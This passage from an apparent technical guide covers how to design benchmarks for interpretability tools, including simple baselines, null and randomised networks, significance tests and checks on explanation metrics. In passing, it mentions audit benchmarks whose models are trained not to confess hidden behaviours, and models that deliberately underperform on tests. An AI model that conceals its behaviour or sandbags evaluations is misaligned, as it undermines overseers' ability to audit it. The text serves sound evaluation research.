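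A designer can respond by including simple methods in the ranking. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) does this for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma-2 models. In the detection test, each method scores texts for the presence of a concept, and its result is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, each method tries to make the model write about the concept. A language model then grades the text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is low if any of these grades is low.

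| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
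| Best fine-tuning method | – | 0.741 |

The tools score about 0.94 at detecting concepts from activations, only slightly better than the simple method of counting words, which scores 0.914 without using the network. The concepts may well be present in the activations, but this test gives little evidence of that beyond what the words already reveal.

Word counting may have scored higher because of how the researchers made the data. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contained the concepts, while the Gemma models wrote most of those that didn't, so differences in style could help separate them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that word counting exploits statistical biases in generated text. That makes it more useful as a baseline, because a probe could exploit the same biases without anyone noticing.

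Adding simple methods changed the steering ranking even more. ReFT-r1 ranked first among the tools that steer activations, but fifth when prompting and three kinds of fine-tuning were included. The table also shows that the SAEs scored poorly on detection in large part because their features were chosen by description. Choosing a feature with labelled examples instead raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, but did not improve steering.

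### Making the comparison fair

A simple baseline is informative only if it gets the same resources as the tool. Pando matches these resources well, since every investigator sees the same ten answers and uses the same language models. AuditBench keeps the investigator the same but not the number of answers it sees. A designer should fix the number of prompts, the computing time and the labelled examples, and should count whatever a tool uses on the investigator's behalf.

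The designer can also choose tasks that ordinary testing is unlikely to solve. Pando limits the number of answers, and AuditBench trains its models not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. But such tasks may become easier. Adding a helper to the text-continuation tool raised AuditBench's success rate by more than 20 points. The designer should therefore rerun the baselines whenever a better investigator or prompting method appears.

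These precautions can show that a tool is useful, but not that its account of the network is correct, because different mechanisms can produce the same answers. For example, relevance patching helps predict which details affect a decision, but it doesn't establish where the network stores those details or how it combines them.

### Reporting the gain

Suppose one group tests tool A and another tests tool B on the same 100 hidden behaviours, but the second group uses a more capable investigator.

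| | Found with the tool | Found without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Tool B | 75% | 70% | 5 points |

A ranking by total discoveries would put tool B first, even though its investigator could find most of the behaviours without it. Tool A added more discoveries, but a fair ranking would require the same investigator to use both tools, since a tool can add less when the investigator is already strong.

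The gain also needs a margin of error. Suppose tool A's investigator found 40 behaviours both with and without the tool, 20 only with it and 5 only without it. The net gain is 20 − 5 = 15 behaviours. Treating the behaviours as a random sample, the standard error is

√(20 + 5 − 15²/100) ≈ 4.8 points

which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 24 points. The benchmark should therefore report a gain of 15 points for tool A, with this interval, rather than a success rate of 60 per cent.

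## Testing on networks that contain nothing to find

A benchmark also needs null networks, which lack the mechanism in question, because a tool that always reports a finding will look good if every test network contains something to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time tested many locations in the brain without correcting for chance, and it found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Attribution maps, probes, SAEs, circuits and non-linear alignment maps have similarly produced plausible explanations of random neural networks.

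### Maps that survived random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) popularised this kind of test for saliency maps of images, also called attribution maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks reproduced those labels for more than 95 per cent of the training images. Such a network has memorised its labels and can only guess on new images. If its map matches that of a network trained on the true labels, the map can't explain how the latter relates images to labels.

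| Method | How it makes the map | After randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how a tiny change in each pixel affects the answer | Changes |
| GradCAM | Combines the last convolutional layer's activations, weighted by their gradients | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Calculates the gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU | Hardly changes |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the previous two maps | Hardly changes |
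| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Multiply the pixels by some form of gradient | Looks similar, but the signs change |

Maps from the methods in the last row can look misleadingly good. A bird's outline stays visible even when the gradients are random, because the calculation includes the picture. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost immediately, but it did not when they ignored the signs. A designer has to decide which comparison matches the tool's claim.

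Guided backpropagation also produced maps much like those of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. Edges often outline the object in a photograph, so people can easily mistake them for an explanation.

### Why a changed map can still be wrong

Passing this test doesn't make a map accurate. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared the randomisation test with one that blurs parts of an image and measures the effect on the network's answer. Guided backpropagation did better on the blurring test than several gradient methods that had beaten it on the randomisation one.

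Noise is one reason. A common measure of the similarity between two maps, A and B, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + c) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + c)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and c is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the measure treats them as almost completely different. A tool that returned random dots would therefore pass easily. Gradients in networks with ReLU also resemble noise, which improves their score.

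The other reason is that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake in a photograph, nothing above them can either, so an accurate map should mark the lake as irrelevant both before and after randomisation. In a network with skip connections, which carry activations around a layer, randomising that layer may barely change the output, as Binder and colleagues found in ResNet-34, an image classifier. A designer should therefore check how much the network's behaviour changed before expecting the map to change, and use null networks alongside tests with known answers.

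### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Starting weights | The model as it was before training |
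| Re-randomised | New random weights throughout, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, but with the trained vectors that represent words at the input and output |
| Noise control | Trained weights, but a new random input vector every time a token occurs |

For each SAE, the researchers scored automatically generated descriptions of 100 features. A language model used each description to judge whether the tokens (words or parts of words) highlighted in other texts had activated the feature. The score is the chance that the model rates a correct highlighting above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

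The scores for the trained and randomised versions were often similar and, in the 6.9B model, overlapped across layers. The noise control scored close to 0.5, so the test could detect a complete lack of consistent structure. On reconstruction measures, the randomised models also tended to be closer to the trained model than to the noise control. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change the pattern in the two model sizes tested.

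The descriptions may have scored well because many features in the randomised models responded to a single token, such as "trainers" or "papers", which is easy to describe. The researchers measured this with token entropy,

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token t, across its strongest examples. A feature that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits. One that responds equally to "growth", "trade", "profit" and "wages" has an entropy of 2 bits.

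In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not show the same rise. But entropy alone is a poor measure of abstraction, because it was highest in the noise control, whose features responded to many tokens for no describable reason. The trained 6.9B model stood out because some of its features had both high entropy and good descriptions. A benchmark should therefore report entropy and description quality together.

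*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* offers another way to separate the two cases. SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 also had features with high description scores, but these features did not reappear when the SAEs were retrained from different seeds. A designer could add this check without knowing what any feature means.

### Choosing how to randomise

A null network should differ from the real one in what it learned and in as little else as possible. An untrained network often fails this requirement because training changes the size of the weights as well as their arrangement. Suppose the weights in one layer have a standard deviation of 0.02 before training and 0.05 afterwards. Given the same input, the untrained layer's outputs will typically be 2.5 times smaller. A tool that ignores small activations might then find less in the untrained network only because of this difference in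 scale.

Drawing new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights removes this difference. In experiments by Heap and colleagues, models re-randomised this way resembled the trained models more closely than models with starting weights did, especially in the total strength of SAE features in larger models. The researchers suspect that the size of the weights explains this, but they did not test it separately.

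Even when a random weight matrix has the same mean and variance as a trained one, the trained matrix may act strongly along a few directions while the random one spreads its effect more evenly. A stricter null would take the singular value decomposition of each trained matrix, USVᵀ, keep the strengths in S, and replace U and V with random orthogonal matrices. The designer could then tell whether a tool responds to the learned directions or only to differences in strength between directions.

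### Do random networks compute something too?

It would be wrong to count every feature found in a random network as a false discovery. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of a few active features and D contains their directions. Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active. An SAE that recovers those features has correctly described the activations. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks could make data look sparser, even when the input was noise. They leave open which of these effects explains their results on language models.

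Whether a finding in a random network is a false positive therefore depends on the claim being made. It can be true that a random network's activations distinguish the word "trainers", but not that training taught the network this feature. Adebayo and colleagues similarly argue that an attribution method that ignores the weights may still reveal something about the architecture, but shouldn't be used to debug what a particular network learned.

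Trained and random networks differ clearly in some tests. Heap and colleagues describe an earlier study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. They suggest language differs because its concepts are often rare and tied to particular words. Another possible reason is that the pieces' positions must be worked out from the moves, so a network that merely passes on its input won't make them easy to read. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly recommends contrasting its probing tasks with one whose answer can't be read linearly from the input tokens.

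The other exception is a 2023 study of one-layer transformers, in which automatic description scores separated trained from random models well. Heap and colleagues found a similar gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed in larger ones. The SAEs also grew with the models, so the experiment doesn't show whether model size or SAE size narrowed the gap. A designer can't assume a score that passes on a small network will still work on a large one.

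### A significance test for interpretability

One random network might score unusually high or low by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes running the whole tool on many null networks, including any training the tool needs, and calculating

p = (1 + number of nulls that score at least as high as the real network) / (1 + number of nulls)

If 3 of 99 null networks score at least as high as the real one, p = (1 + 3)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. A score this high would be fairly unusual if the real network were no different from the nulls. This p-value doesn't mean the explanation has a 96 per cent chance of being right.

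The number of nulls limits how small p can be. With 20, the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 99 it is 0.01. This limit matters when a tool searches many layers. If someone tests 12 layers separately at the 0.05 level and there is nothing to find, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 12, giving a threshold of about 0.0042, which requires at least 239 nulls. Alternatively, the designer can take the best layer's score from every network, including the nulls, and run a single test on those scores.

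The paper lists several kinds of null. The questions in this table follow from what each one leaves intact.

| Null | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights randomised | Architecture and inputs | Did training contribute to the result? |
| One block reset | Everything the other blocks learned | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Rotated activations | Linear information and distances | Does the result depend on particular neurons? |
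| Partly trained checkpoint | Architecture and early learning | Did the result appear only later in training? |
| Shuffled labels | Network and inputs | Could the tool fit arbitrary labels just as well? |

A null can be unsuitable for a particular tool. For example, a linear probe should do equally well after a rotation because it can rotate its own direction to match, so failing to beat this null is not a flaw in the probe. "Shuffled labels" can also refer to two different tests. One shuffles the labels given to a probe, which is a form of control task. The other retrains the network on shuffled labels, as Adebayo and colleagues did, to test whether an explanation depends on what the network learned.

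Some of these nulls take little compute to make. Rotating activations or shuffling a probe's labels requires no new network, and resetting a block requires no retraining of the rest of the network. But for a tool such as an SAE, retraining the tool on every null may take most of the compute.

### What the test changed for probes

The paper applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. The first task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the average activations in each layer of BERT. Every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random networks. The trained model's advantage over them did grow in later layers, so the result doesn't prove that training added nothing.

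In the second task, the probe identified parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The other layers still contain the information, but much of it is already in the input word vectors and survives random processing. Comparing the probe with a random network, rather than with guessing, leaves out this information and measures what training added.

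The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The random networks kept the trained word vectors, which already explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. The activations after the last random layer explained about 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the gap was about 25 times the typical spread among the random networks' scores. A modest improvement can therefore be highly significant when the random networks all score about the same, so a benchmark should report the size of the gap as well as the p-value.

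### Randomising part of the tool

A designer can also keep the real network and stop the tool from learning properly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) does this in three ways. A frozen decoder fixes the sparse autoencoder's directions at random values. A frozen encoder fixes the random weights that determine which inputs activate each feature, although its thresholds can still change. A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

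These are the results for one popular SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

| SAE | Variation explained | Sparse probing, one feature | Editing facts (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Scores for automatic descriptions differed even less between the SAEs, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, about 30 per cent of features still scored above 0.7.

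Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. They take the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline comes close on all of them. Across two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variation in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. With only three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the scores are equal.

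The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. The directions in the table's frozen decoder came from a distribution fitted to real activations. With directions drawn uniformly from all possible directions, the decoder explained only 0.430 of the variation. A soft-frozen direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point still has a component of 0.6 at right angles to it (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which leaves considerable room to learn. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which reduces this component to about 0.31, explained variation fell to 0.691, probing to 0.637 and editing to 0.681.

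Even so, the gaps on some tests are so small that a high score is unconvincing by itself. At a later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so the test could barely distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs. They support this with artificial data containing 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. If a benchmark published the frozen scores beside the ordinary ones, readers could see how much of each score depends on learning all parts of the SAE.

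### Random concepts and altered labels

Scores need null tests too. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja checked three measures of how well a set of concepts accounts for an image classifier's answers. An explanation here is a list of directions, each weighted by importance. The measures combine these directions into a predicted answer and compare it with the network's answer.

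They started with a perfect explanation, taken from the weights of the network's final layer. They then randomised the importance weights, and then the directions too. The table shows how often the class predicted from each explanation matched the network's.

| Explanation | ICE | C-SHAP | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Random importance weights | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% |
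| Everything random | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% |

ICE did not detect the random importance weights because its calculation does not use them. C-SHAP rated the completely random explanation far above the perfect one. It trains a small network to turn concepts into answers, and that network may have learned to extract the answers from the random concepts. SURF, the researchers' own measure, sums the concepts, weighted by importance, and needs no training.

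SURF's scores were in the right order, but its class predictions alone would have made random importance weights look nearly harmless. A separate measure, for which zero is a perfect score, compared the probabilities of all the classes. It rose from 0 to 0.862 when only the importance weights were random, and to 0.883 when everything was random. The perfect explanation also has the form that SURF assumes, a weighted sum in the final layer, so this test can't show that SURF would work for earlier layers.

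Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested measures of written descriptions by altering the labels instead. Their example is a neuron that responds to pets. It is active for the first three of these six pictures: a dog, a cat, a dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Active pictures that fit it (recall) | Fitting pictures that are active (precision) | Overlap |
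|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't distinguish "pet" from the broader "animal", and precision can't distinguish it from the narrower "dog". Overlap, the Jaccard index applied to pictures, correctly ranks "pet" first. For a more general test, the researchers randomly removed half of a correct concept's labels, then separately added enough false labels to double the total. A good measure should fall in both cases.

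Of the 18 measures tested, only five passed clearly: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, overlap and the area under the precision-recall curve. The others often failed on rare concepts. Suppose a neuron responds to 10 of 100,000 pictures, and a description that matched exactly those 10 is changed to include 10 wrong ones as well. Accuracy falls only from 100 to 99.99 per cent, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. Both measures that CoSy uses to judge descriptions of neurons failed the test with missing labels.

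The choice of examples can also make a good measure unreliable. Correlation passed on an ordinary sample but failed to detect extra labels when half the sample consisted of the examples that activated the neuron most strongly. Many automatic description tests oversample active examples in some way, so they may score broad descriptions too highly. Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing both tests necessary but not sufficient for a reliable measure.

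### Null networks that can do the task

A tool can score higher on the trained network than on every random network and still be wrong. In the earlier example of a network that copies its input to two nodes, a circuit containing only one node would probably pass this test, yet it leaves out half of the mechanism. A probe can also pass by finding learned information that the network never uses. Neither result is due to chance, so adding more random networks won't expose the mistake.

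Random networks are also easy to recognise. A tool might report a mechanism whenever it detects some general sign of training, such as a few unusually strong directions. The cases above therefore suggest that the most useful nulls are trained networks that perform well but lack the mechanism the tool looks for. For a tool that looks for sorting, the designer could include networks that solve the permutation task by counting. For a tool that looks for planted behaviours, the designer could fine-tune models in the same way on neutral data, so that both groups contain traces of fine-tuning.

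The benchmark should mix these networks in with the others and accept "nothing found" as an answer. It can then measure false alarms directly. Suppose a tool reports a hidden rule in 70 per cent of the networks that have one and 30 per cent of those that don't. If half of the networks have a rule, 70 per cent of its reports are correct. But if only one in ten has a rule, the share of correct reports is

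(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.07 / 0.34

or about 21 per cent. Hidden rules may be much rarer in the models people want to audit than in a benchmark, so the designer should publish the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately. Users can then repeat this calculation with their own estimate of how common such rules are.
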